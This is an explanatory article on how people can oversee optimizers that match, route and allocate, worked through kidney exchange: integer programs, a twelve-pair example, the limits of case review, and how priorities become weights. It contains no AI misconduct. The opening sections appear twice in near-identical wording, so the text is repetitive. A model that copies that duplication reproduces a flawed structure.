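# Human oversight of optimizers that match, route and allocate

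## What combinatorial optimizers do and why case-by-case review fails

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best plan in a finite but very large set, and a program that does this is a combinatorial optimizer. The plans may be ways to pair kidney donors with patients, assign pupils to schools, or route buses through a city. Hospitals, school districts and transport departments routinely act on the results, though nobody has looked at more than a small fraction of the alternatives.

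An official who reviews a refused benefit claim can read the file and ask whether the decision fits the facts. An optimizer's decisions are harder to review this way because it produces one plan for everybody at once, and the reasons for any one person's place in it are mostly in other people's files.

### The vocabulary

A decision variable is a quantity the optimizer can set. It is often a yes or no, written 1 or 0, such as whether a bus serves a particular stop or a donor gives to a particular patient. A plan is a setting of all the variables together. The objective is the formula that scores each plan, and a weight is a number in that formula that sets how much one consideration counts against another. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score, such as not exceeding the number of seats on a bus. A plan that meets all the constraints is feasible, and a feasible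 plan is optimal if no other feasible plan scores higher. If the variables must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are weighted sums of them, the problem is an integer program.

In a matching problem, the optimizer pairs people with partners or places, such as patients with donors. In a routing problem, it assigns stops to vehicles and sets the order of visits. In an allocation problem, it divides a scarce supply, such as operating slots, among the people who want it.

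People affected by an optimizer's decision tend to ask about their own case. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a patient who wants to know why a surgery-planning program denied an earlier date, and officials who want to know why a disaster-relief depot went to another region. Both questions are reasonable, but neither can be answered by looking only at that patient or region.

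### Kidney exchange as an integer program

Around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help, according to figures that Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, cite. A kidney exchange is a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In a two-way exchange, each pair's donor gives to the other pair's patient. In a longer one the gifts go round a circle, so that every donor gives and every patient receives. Britain permits circles, or cycles, of two or three pairs and looks for the best combination four times a year, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* explains. (Many schemes also run chains, which begin with a donor who has no patient in the scheme. They enter the mathematics much as cycles do, and the worked example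 below leaves them out.)

Nearly all schemes cap the length of a cycle. Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so a donor whose partner has already received a kidney could back out. Surgeons therefore prefer to operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) estimates that a cycle of *k* pairs needs 3*k* to 6*k* doctors, about 4*k* nurses and almost 2*k* operating rooms. A cycle of four pairs would need at least a dozen doctors and nearly eight rooms. Long cycles are also fragile, because one illness can stop every transplant in the cycle. Caps are typically between two and five pairs, according to *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2023).

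To turn this into a computation, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, follow the standard method. They draw one point for each patient-donor pair, and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the donor in the first could give to the patient in the second. A permitted cycle is a closed loop of arrows no longer than the cap. The integer program has one yes-or-no variable *x(c)* for each permitted cycle *c*:

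```
maximize     Σ w(c) · x(c)     over all permitted cycles c
subject to   Σ x(c) ≤ 1        for each pair, over the cycles containing it
             x(c) = 0 or 1     for each permitted cycle c
```

The top line is the objective. The weight *w(c)* is the sum of the weights of the transplants in the cycle. If every transplant has weight 1, *w(c)* is the number of patients the cycle serves, and the program maximizes the number of transplants. The middle line prevents any pair from taking part in two cycles, because no donor can give two kidneys.

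The cap on cycle length makes this hard. If only two-way exchanges are allowed, the task is to pick as many swaps as possible with no pair in common, and fast algorithms for that are long established. With no cap, an optimizer can assign every donor kidney to exactly one patient, letting a patient "keep" their own donor's kidney for a score of zero. Any such assignment breaks up into cycles, and the best one is easy to find, but the method doesn't limit how long the cycles are. Abraham and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed cap of three or more, which means no known method is sure to solve every case in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the pool's size.

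NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real pools are often easier to solve. Barkel and colleagues ran 49 methods on 4,320 artificial instances that resemble British data, with 50 to 1,000 pairs, caps of three to six, and chains. Given an hour for each instance, the best of their standard models found a provably optimal plan for almost 85%. Computers can therefore usually find an optimal plan, but the search is still too long for a person to retrace.

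### A pool of twelve pairs

A pool small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty better. Ten of its pairs, numbered 1 to 10, are ordinary. The other two contain the hard-to-match patients H1 and H2, who each have a donor of their own but are compatible with very few others. The scheme caps cycles at four pairs, and medical compatibility permits exactly five exchanges:

- *a* = {1, 2, 3, 4}
- *b* = {5, 6}
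- *c* = {7, 8, 9, 10}
- *d* = {1, 5, H1}
- *e* = {6, 7, H2}

Pairs 2, 3 and 4 also appear in only one exchange here, but an ordinary pair can expect new partners as others register, while H1 and H2 cannot count on that. Their real counterparts are patients with antibodies against most people's tissue. British doctors grade patients by the share of a panel of 10,000 donor types that they would react against. Between April 2021 and March 2025, the British scheme found transplants for 57% of registered patients in the lowest band (0 to 9%) and for three of the 96 patients at 100%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025).

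With every transplant weighing 1, the integer program for the pool is:

```
maximize     4a + 2b + 4c + 3d + 3e
subject to   a + d ≤ 1     (pair 1)
             b + d ≤ 1     (pair 5)
             b + e ≤ 1     (pair 6)
             c + e ≤ 1     (pair 7)
             a, b, c, d, e = 0 or 1
```

The other eight pairs need no line of their own, since each occurs in a single exchange. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 settings, of which 13 are feasible (counting the one in which nobody swaps). Most of the 13 leave room for another exchange. Four do not, and these are the only serious candidates:

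| Exchanges carried out | Transplants | Hard-to-match patients served | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8,9,10} | 10 | none | H1, H2 |
| {1,5,H1}, {7,8,9,10} | 7 | H1 | 2, 3, 4, 6, H2 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {6,7,H2} | 7 | H2 | 5, 8, 9, 10, H1 |
| {1,5,H1}, {6,7,H2} | 6 | H1 and H2 | 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 |

An optimizer that maximizes the number of transplants picks the plan with ten, which leaves out both hard-to-match patients, H1 and H2. But the constraints matter as much as the objective. If the cap were lowered to three, as in Britain, both four-way exchanges would be ruled out, and the best remaining plan would be the one with six transplants, which includes H1 and H2. A limit that hospitals adopt for operating-room reasons would then determine whether the two hardest-to-match patients receive transplants, even though it doesn't mention them.

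### Too many plans, and no separate cases

Suppose a review board wants to oversee such a scheme in the familiar way, by going through decisions and correcting the bad ones. One obvious obstacle is the number of alternatives. In markets that Abraham and colleagues simulated from American data, 100 patients produced about 2,760 possible two-way and three-way cycles on average, and 5,000 patients produced about 360 million. A plan is a selection of these cycles, and the number of possible selections from 2,760 cycles has 831 digits. Most of these selections are infeasible because they use some pair more than once, but many feasible ones remain. Two-way swaps alone could serve 40 of the 100 patients on average, which takes twenty swaps with no pair in common. Any selection from those twenty swaps is a feasible plan, so there are more than a million feasible plans.

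A board could easily confirm that a plan is feasible, meaning that every donor is compatible and nobody is used twice. But it could not tell from the plan alone whether another plan would have saved more people.

More computing power or a bigger staff might ease that trouble, but the cases would still depend on one another. Suppose a reviewer opens H1's file in the twelve-pair pool and sees a patient with a willing donor, few prospects, and a medically sound exchange, {1,5,H1}, that the optimizer passed over. On that file alone, there is a good case for overruling the optimizer, so the reviewer forces H1 in.

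Pair 1 is now in the new exchange, so {1,2,3,4} cannot go ahead and pairs 2, 3 and 4 lose their transplants. Pair 5 has moved as well, so pair 6 loses its partner. The program's best option for the rest of the pool is to keep {7,8,9,10}. H1 gains a transplant, four other patients lose theirs, and the total falls from ten to seven. None of the four appears in the file the reviewer read or in the exchange the reviewer approved. A second reviewer might then try to help pair 6, which lost its place only because pair 5 moved, by approving {6,7,H2}. Pair 6 and H2 would then get transplants, but pairs 8, 9 and 10 would lose theirs.

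None of this shows that overruling the optimizer is wrong. Some people would defend seven transplants that include H1, or six that include both hard-to-match patients, as fairer than ten that include neither. But that judgement requires comparing whole plans, and the reviewer made it without seeing any of them.

H1's outcome also depended on a stranger, the donor in pair 3. If that donor had withdrawn before the match, {1,2,3,4} would have been impossible, the best plan would have been {1,5,H1} with {7,8,9,10}, and H1 would have received a transplant. A reviewer could not discover this from H1's file alone, however carefully they read it.

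The British rules contain a real example of the problem. A clerical error sometimes keeps a pair out of a matching run. If NHS Blood and Transplant made the error, it may declare the run void and repeat it with the missing pair included. The repeat can produce a different plan, in which somebody who already had an offer loses the transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), in force since April, gives that person priority on the national transplant list, and extra waiting points if they enter the next run. If a hospital made the error, however, the original result stands and the pair left out gets no priority. Either way, one wrongly handled case leaves somebody worse off, and who that is depends on who made the error.

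Case-level oversight, the review of single decisions, is still useful for checking whether a particular transplant is safe. Laboratories test the blood of each matched donor and patient before surgery, and clinicians consider beforehand whether a donor with unusual arteries, for example, would suit a particular recipient. Each question concerns one donor and one patient, so a specialist can answer it from the file. A specialist who says no also changes other people's prospects, but the reason for refusing is that the transplant would be unsafe, and that holds whatever the rest of the plan looks like.

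### What an overseer can ask instead

The alternative is rule-level oversight, in which people review the objective and constraints that produce the individual decisions, as well as the overall results. Reviewers need to answer four questions.

1. Is the objective right?
2. Did the program solve the problem as stated?
3. Did the operator follow the announced rule?
4. Did the results match the predictions?

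They are easy to confuse, because a failure on any of them can produce the same disappointing outcome. Suppose the twelve-pair scheme announces that it will maximize transplants with a cap of four, and at the end of the quarter only six patients have new kidneys. The scheme's committee may have privately agreed that the announced goal was a poor one and preferred another plan all along, in which case the dispute is about the objective and the count of six doesn't matter. The program may have stopped its search early and returned {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}, a feasible plan with six transplants. A programmer may have typed in a cap of three, in which case the program found the true optimum of a problem that nobody had announced. Or everything may have run correctly and produced the plan with ten, but then a donor in {1,2,3,4} fell ill and the whole cycle collapsed.

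## What combinatorial optimizers do and why case-by-case review fails

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best plan in a finite but very large set, such as all the ways to pair kidney donors with patients, assign pupils to schools, or route buses around a city. A program that does this search is a combinatorial optimizer. Hospitals, school districts and transport departments routinely act on the results, though nobody has looked at more than a small fraction of the alternatives.

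That makes oversight awkward. An official who reviews a refused benefit claim can read the facts in the file and ask whether the decision fits them. But an optimizer produces one plan for everybody, and the reasons for any one person's place in it are mostly in other people's files.

### The vocabulary

A decision variable is a quantity that the program sets. It is often a yes or no, written as 1 or 0, such as whether a bus serves a particular stop or a donor gives to a particular patient. A plan assigns a value to every variable. The objective is the formula that scores every possible plan, and a weight is a number in that formula that determines how much one consideration counts against another. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score, such as a bus carrying no more passengers than it has seats. A plan that meets all the constraints is feasible, and a feasible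 plan is optimal if no other feasible plan scores higher. If the variables must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are weighted sums, the problem is an integer program.

In a matching problem, the optimizer pairs people with partners or places, such as patients with donors. In a routing problem, it assigns stops to vehicles and sets the order of visits. In an allocation problem, it divides a scarce supply, such as operating slots, among the people who want it.

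People affected by an optimizer's decision tend to ask about their own case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a patient asking why a surgery-planning program denied them an earlier date and officials asking why a disaster-relief depot went to another region. Both questions are reasonable, but neither can be answered by discussing only that patient or region.

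### Kidney exchange as an integer program

Around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help, according to figures that Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, cite. A kidney exchange is a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In a two-way exchange, each pair's donor gives to the other pair's patient. In a longer one the gifts go round a circle, so that every donor gives and every patient receives. Britain permits circles, or cycles, of two or three pairs and looks for the best combination four times a year, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* explains. (Many schemes also run chains, which begin with a donor who has no patient in the scheme. They enter the mathematics much as cycles do, and the worked example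 below leaves them out.)

Many schemes cap the length of a cycle. Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so a donor could back out once their partner has received a kidney. To prevent this, surgeons prefer to operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (2007), estimate that a cycle of *k* pairs needs 3*k* to 6*k* doctors, about 4*k* nurses and almost 2*k* operating rooms. A four-pair cycle would need at least a dozen doctors and nearly eight rooms. Long cycles are also fragile because one illness can stop all the transplants in them. Caps are typically between two and five, according to *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2023).

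To turn this into a computation, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, follow the standard method. They draw one point for each patient-donor pair, and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the donor in the first could give to the patient in the second. A permitted cycle is a closed loop of arrows no longer than the cap. The integer program has one yes-or-no variable *x(c)* for each permitted cycle *c*:

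```
maximize     Σ w(c) · x(c)     over all permitted cycles c
subject to   Σ x(c) ≤ 1        for each pair, over the cycles containing it
             x(c) = 0 or 1     for each permitted cycle c
```

The top line is the objective, where *w(c)* is the total weight of the transplants in the cycle. If every transplant has weight 1, *w(c)* is the number of patients the cycle serves, and the program maximizes the number of transplants. The middle line prevents any pair from taking part in two cycles, because no donor can give two kidneys.

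The cap on cycle length makes this problem hard. If a scheme allows only two-way exchanges, the task is to pick as many swaps as possible with no pair in common, and fast algorithms for that have existed for decades. With no cap, the scheme can assign every donor kidney to exactly one patient, letting a patient "keep" their own donor's kidney for a score of zero. Any such assignment breaks up into cycles, and the best one is easy to find, but this method doesn't limit how long the cycles are. Abraham and colleagues proved that for any fixed cap of three or more the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve every case in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the pool's size.

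NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real pools are often easier. Barkel and colleagues tested 49 methods on 4,320 artificial instances that resemble British data, with 50 to 1,000 pairs, caps of three to six, and chains. Given an hour per instance, the best of their standard models found an optimal plan for almost 85%. Computers can therefore usually find an optimal plan, but not in steps that a person could follow.

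### A pool of twelve pairs

The difficulty for a human overseer is easier to see in a pool small enough to check by hand. Ten of its pairs, numbered 1 to 10, are ordinary. The other two contain the hard-to-match patients H1 and H2, who each have a donor of their own but are compatible with very few others. The scheme caps cycles at four pairs, and medical compatibility permits exactly five exchanges:

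- *a* = {1, 2, 3, 4}
- *b* = {5, 6}
- *c* = {7, 8, 9, 10}
- *d* = {1, 5, H1}
- *e* = {6, 7, H2}

Pairs 2, 3 and 4 also appear in only one exchange here, but an ordinary pair can expect new partners as others register, while H1 and H2 cannot count on that. H1 and H2 represent patients with antibodies against most people's tissue. British doctors grade patients by the percentage of a panel of 10,000 donor types that they would react against. Between April 2021 and March 2025, the British scheme produced transplants for 57% of registered patients in the lowest band (0 to 9%) and for three of the 96 patients at 100%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025).

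With every transplant weighing 1, the integer program for the pool is:

```
maximize     4a + 2b + 4c + 3d + 3e
subject to   a + d ≤ 1     (pair 1)
             b + d ≤ 1     (pair 5)
             b + e ≤ 1     (pair 6)
             c + e ≤ 1     (pair 7)
             a, b, c, d, e = 0 or 1
```

The other eight pairs need no line of their own, since each occurs in a single exchange. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 settings, of which 13 are feasible (counting the one in which nobody swaps). Nine of the 13 leave room for another exchange. The remaining four are the matchings to which nothing can be added:

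| Exchanges carried out | Transplants | Hard-to-match patients served | Pairs without a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8,9,10} | 10 | none | H1, H2 |
| {1,5,H1}, {7,8,9,10} | 7 | H1 | 2, 3, 4, 6, H2 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {6,7,H2} | 7 | H2 | 5, 8, 9, 10, H1 |
| {1,5,H1}, {6,7,H2} | 6 | H1 and H2 | 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 |

An optimizer that maximizes the number of transplants picks the plan with ten, which leaves out both hard-to-match patients. But the constraints matter as much as the objective. Lowering the cap to three, as in Britain, rules out both four-way exchanges, and the best remaining plan is the one with six transplants, which includes H1 and H2. A limit that hospitals adopt to suit their operating rooms would then determine whether the two hardest-to-match patients get transplants.

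### Too many plans, and no separate cases

The number of alternatives is an obvious obstacle for a review board that tries to oversee such a scheme in the familiar way, by going through decisions and correcting the bad ones. In markets that Abraham and colleagues simulated from American data, 100 patients gave rise to about 2,760 possible two-way and three-way cycles on average, and 5,000 patients to about 360 million. A plan is a selection of these cycles, and the number of possible selections from 2,760 cycles has 831 digits. Most selections are infeasible because they use some pair more than once, but many feasible ones remain. Two-way swaps alone could serve 40 of the 100 patients on average, which takes twenty swaps with no pair in common. Any selection from those twenty swaps is also a feasible plan, so they alone give more than a million plans.

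A board could easily confirm that a plan is feasible by checking that every donor is compatible and no pair is in two exchanges. But it couldn't tell from the plan alone whether another plan would have saved more people.

A bigger staff might ease that problem, but the cases would still depend on one another. Suppose a reviewer opens H1's file in the twelve-pair pool. It shows a patient with a willing donor, few prospects, and a medically sound exchange, {1,5,H1}, that the optimizer passed over. Read alone, the file seems to justify overruling the optimizer, so the reviewer forces H1 in.

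Pair 1 is now in the new exchange, so {1,2,3,4} cannot go ahead and pairs 2, 3 and 4 lose their transplants. Pair 5 has moved too, which leaves pair 6 without a partner. The program's best option for the rest of the pool is to keep {7,8,9,10}. H1 gains a kidney but four other patients lose theirs, so the total falls from ten to seven. None of the four appears in the file the reviewer read or in the exchange the reviewer approved. A colleague might then review pair 6, which lost its place for reasons unrelated to the pair itself, and rescue it with {6,7,H2}. H2 then gets a transplant too, but pairs 8, 9 and 10 lose theirs.

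Overruling the optimizer may still be right. Some people would defend seven transplants that include H1, or six that include both hard-to-match patients, as fairer than ten that include neither. But that is a judgement about whole plans, and the reviewer made it without seeing any of them.

The dependence also runs the other way. If the donor in pair 3 had withdrawn before the match, {1,2,3,4} would have been impossible, and the best plan would have been {1,5,H1} with {7,8,9,10}. H1 would then have had a transplant because a stranger withdrew, which a reviewer could not discover from H1's file alone, however carefully they read it.

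British kidney transplant rules determine who may lose out when a clerical error keeps a pair out of a matching run. If NHS Blood and Transplant made the error, it may void the run and repeat it with the missing pair included. The repeat can produce a different plan that leaves out somebody who had already been offered a transplant. *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the NHS Blood and Transplant policy in force since April, gives that person priority on the national transplant list and extra waiting points if they enter the next run. If a hospital made the error, the original result stands and the missing pair gets no priority.

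Case-level oversight, the review of single decisions, is still useful for questions about one donor and one patient, which a specialist can answer from the file. Laboratories test the blood of each matched donor and patient before surgery, and clinicians consider beforehand whether a donor with, for example, more than one renal artery would suit a particular recipient. Refusing a match on such grounds also changes other people's prospects, but the reason for refusing is valid regardless of the rest of the plan.

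### What an overseer can ask instead

The alternative is rule-level oversight, in which people review the overall results and the objective and constraints that produce the individual decisions. Reviewers have four main questions to answer.

1. Is the objective right?
2. Did the program solve the problem as stated?
3. Did the operator follow the announced rule?
4. Did the results match the predictions?

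They are easy to confuse because a failure in any of them can produce the same disappointing outcome. Suppose a quarter ends with only six patients in the twelve-pair pool having received kidneys. The published objective may give hard-to-match patients so much weight that the plan with both of them beats the plan with ten transplants, in which case anyone who dislikes the result disagrees with the objective. Perhaps the objective counts only transplants, but the program stopped its search early and returned {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}. Perhaps the announced rule allows cycles of four but a programmer entered a limit of three, so the program found the optimum for a problem that nobody had announced. Or perhaps the program worked correctly and produced the plan with ten, but a donor in {1,2,3,4} then fell ill and none of that cycle's four transplants took place.

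Each cause calls for different evidence. Whether the objective is right is a moral and medical question, though in practice a committee often sets the weights in a way that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc. A mathematical proof can show whether the program solved the stated problem. Checking whether it followed the announced rule is possible only if that rule is precise. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes a precise rule for Britain, which ranks five goals in strict order. The number of "effective" two-way exchanges comes first and the total number of transplants second. A program that put the total first could solve its problem correctly and still break the policy.

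The British optimizer counts transplants that look possible on paper, and NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 71% of those identified between April 2021 and March 2025 went ahead. This matters when choosing an objective, because the plan that looks best on paper may fail laboratory tests. The British optimizer's top objective partly allows for this by giving credit for a three-way exchange that contains a workable two-way one, so that two patients can still have their transplants if the third pair drops out.

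Kidney exchanges maximize a score, but many school districts instead run a fixed procedure such as deferred acceptance. Pupils apply down their lists, and schools provisionally hold their highest-priority applicants until no school rejects anyone. With no score to maximize, reviewers have to examine the priorities and the procedure, and check whether the program carried out the steps. Families can check part of this themselves, because a school that rejected their child should not have admitted anyone with lower priority. By contrast, H1 could not check whether the plan with ten transplants was the best available without knowing the medical compatibility of every other pair in the pool.

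## How moral priorities become weights

The program for the twelve-pair pool counts every transplant as 1, so it leaves out H1 and H2. If the people who run the scheme think hard-to-match patients deserve some priority, they have to write that view into the program. There are three common ways to do this.

One way to prioritize hard-to-match patients is to add points for their transplants. If a transplant for H1 or H2 scores 1 + *B* and every other transplant scores 1, the plan with ten transplants scores 10, and the six-transplant plan that includes both hard-to-match patients scores 6 + 2*B*. The smaller plan scores higher when *B* exceeds 2. *B* is therefore the number of transplants the scheme would give up to serve one more hard-to-match patient.

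Another method is to rank the goals in strict order. The program picks the plan with ten if the total number of transplants comes first and hard-to-match patients second, and the plan with six if the order is reversed. Strict ranking has no exchange rate between the goals, because even the smallest gain on the first outweighs any loss on the second.

The most cautious option is to keep the original objective and use the priority only to break ties. In the twelve-pair pool, only one plan has ten transplants, so there is no tie to break and the priority does not help H1 or H2.

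### American points and British rankings

The American programme uses points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes national transplant policy, runs a kidney exchange in which the computer picks the set of exchanges with the highest total. These are some of the values in OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), where the percentages are the American version of the British antibody measure:

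| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Every match | 100 |
| Patient would react against 80–84% of donors | 125 |
| Patient would react against 95% | 500 |
| Patient would react against 100% | 2,000 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 |
| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 |
| Patient's own donor has blood type AB | 500 |
| Each year since registration | about 26 |
| Patient's own donor already gave a kidney, but the patient never received one | 1,000,000 |

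The network's list of rule changes, OPTN's *Policies*, runs to November 2025 and includes later amendments to kidney exchange but none to these points.

The million points are really a strict priority in disguise, since no realistic set of other matches would add up to that much. The other values do involve trades, and a change in them can reverse a result. Under the older table, which OPTN described in a 2015 proposal, every patient at 80% or above received the same 125 points. Suppose H1 and H2 are both at 100% and everyone else in the twelve-pair pool earns only the base 100. With the old points, the plan with ten transplants beats the plan with six by 1,000 to 850. With the new ones it loses by 1,000 to 4,600. The table is public, but the notice that went to hospitals, UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, described the changes as "behind-the-scenes" and not visible to users. (UNOS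 is the contractor that ran the matching.)

Britain ranks its goals instead. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's policy, the program first maximizes the number of effective two-way exchanges, then the total number of transplants. Next it minimizes the number of three-way exchanges, and then maximizes how many of those contain a workable two-way exchange. It uses a points score only to choose between plans that tie on all four goals. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier matching run, between 0 and 50 for antibodies, and up to 15 for a good tissue match, plus 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. A patient who would react against every donor type therefore gets 50 points for antibodies, the same as for having been through one more quarterly run.

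A strict order is easier to state and check, and nobody has to defend a figure like 2,000. But it rules out trades that many people would accept, such as doing one fewer transplant overall so that five more hard-to-match patients receive one. If ties are rare, it also makes the lower goals almost irrelevant. Points allow such trades, but they require an exchange rate for every pair of considerations, including pairs the committee may never have compared directly. For example, in the American table, being a child is worth about four years of waiting.

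### Weights from a survey

Neither scheme's rules include a reason for giving 150 points to a past donor or 50 for an earlier run. Freedman and colleagues tried to derive such numbers from the public's judgements.

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider and ten times as something to ignore. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 and 5), followed by general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 and 9) and dependents (18 and 5). The instructions had given age as an example, which the researchers concede probably raised its count.

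The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each one two values. A patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient should get a single available kidney.

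A 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 94.0% of comparisons. The same patient with skin cancer in remission won 76.8%. A 70-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 56.1%, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of their contests. It gives each profile *i* a score *p(i)* so that

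```
probability that people choose i over j  =  p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))
```

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the top score at 1. From the 8,092 choices, they estimated scores of 0.236 for the young light drinker with skin cancer and 0.003 for the bottom profile. The model thus predicts that the top profile beats the young light drinker with skin cancer in 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%, of comparisons.

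The scores measure how reliably respondents chose one patient over another, not how much more they valued that patient's life. A score four times as high therefore doesn't mean that respondents valued one life four times as much. If every respondent thought the first patient should have only slightly higher priority, the model would still put a very large gap between the two patients' scores. Respondents also never weighed two patients of one kind against three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to let the scores affect the number of transplants, and used them only to break ties.

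Their program runs twice. The first run gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. The second run maximizes the profile scores while keeping that number:

```
maximize     Σ s(c) · x(c)      over all permitted cycles c
subject to   Σ |c| · x(c) ≥ Q
             and the constraints of the first run
```

Here *s(c)* is the sum of the profile scores of the patients in cycle *c*, and |*c*| is the number of pairs in it.

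The researchers tested this on a simulated exchange that resembled the American one, with pairs arriving and leaving every day for five years and half of all planned matches falling through. They ran the simulation 20 times with the priorities and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. Every profile had about a 62% chance of a match without the priorities, but with them the top profile was matched nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

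Almost all of that difference fell on pairs with what economists call underdemanded blood types, where the patient is type O, the donor is type AB, or both. These pairs have few possible matches because type O patients can take kidneys only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate under both versions. A priority based on age or drinking, though it appears general, thus mainly affected patients whose blood types already put them at a disadvantage.

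A further experiment kept the order of the profiles but narrowed the weights to a range from 1 down to 0.993, in steps of 0.001. The matches hardly changed, probably because plans with the same number of transplants often differ by one patient taking another's place, and then only the order of the two matters. The exact weights therefore seem to matter little in tie-breaking, but when points can change the number of transplants, their size matters a great deal, as the old and new American tables show.

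### When people disagree

Some survey respondents preferred other profiles to the top one, but when a program uses a single set of scores, their views affect only the average. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same answers to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Each time a pair enters the simulated pool, the program draws one set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to score the possible recipients of that pair's donor. As before, the scores only break ties.

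Freedman then measured where each recipient stood in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 (the most preferred profile) to 8. The median over 50 runs was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities at all. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. The improvement from random draws is partly built in, because the measure uses the same draws that the program was optimizing for. A better argument for random draws is that they spread the chances more evenly. Less popular profiles did better than under fixed scores, and popular ones did somewhat worse. However, two identical patients can get different priority by luck, which is harder to explain to the one given lower priority.

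### The analytic hierarchy process

To weight whole criteria, such as urgency or waiting time, committees often use the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and a calculation turns their answers into percentage weights.

Suppose someone judges that being hard to match matters 3 times as much as waiting time and 5 times as much as living near the donor hospital, and that waiting time matters twice as much as nearness. The answers fill a table in which each row shows how a criterion compares with the others:

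| | Hard to match | Waiting time | Nearness | Product of row | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to match | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.47 | 65% |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 12% |

The weights are the cube roots divided by their total, 3.80. (With more than three criteria, the usual method takes the leading eigenvector of the table, which for three gives the same weights.) The person's answers are slightly inconsistent. Counting being hard to match 3 times as much as waiting, and waiting twice as much as nearness, implies that being hard to match counts 6 times as much as nearness, but the person said 5. The calculated weights give a ratio of about 5.3.

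The scheme rates each patient from 0 to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. A patient rated 0.9 for being hard to match, 0.1 for waiting and 0.5 for nearness scores about 0.67. A patient rated 0.3, 1.0 and 0.9 on the same criteria scores about 0.53. If the scheme rated the first patient 0.6 for difficulty instead of 0.9, the second would score higher, so the rating scales matter as much as the weights.

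OPTN used the process to gather views on how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) reports that 431 people compared eight attributes. On average, the participant groups ranked living close to the donor hospital lowest and medical urgency highest, which the exercise described as a patient who can no longer get dialysis. About 65% of participants worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1% belonged to the general public or described themselves as "other". Larkin warns the committee that the exercise is "not a public opinion survey". OPTN also calculated a version of the results that gives six groups of participants equal influence, but it gives the handful of people in the smallest group as much influence as about 280 hospital staff.

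Alvin Roth, an economist who helped design the first kidney exchanges, objects to the method itself. In a blog post, *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), he argues that it combines opinions in an orderly way but has no way to account for how the criteria affect transplant outcomes, or how they might change the incentives for diagnosis and treatment. Someone who says that urgency matters three times as much as waiting time has not seen how many people would die under that weighting compared with another. Doctors also have a reason to make a diagnosis once it carries points, and one participant in the 2022 exercise opposed priority for medical urgency for this reason, calling it "very prone to gaming".

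The American exchange points show how easily such incentives arise. A patient whose only donor has blood type AB gets 500 points for that. If a second donor of type B joins, the patient gets only 100, because OPTN counts the donor whose blood type earns the fewest points. The rule makes sense, since a patient with two donors is easier to match, but it also gives a family some reason to keep the second donor off the register, an incentive that comparing criteria in pairs would never reveal. Often, though, the extra chances of a match would be worth more than the lost points.

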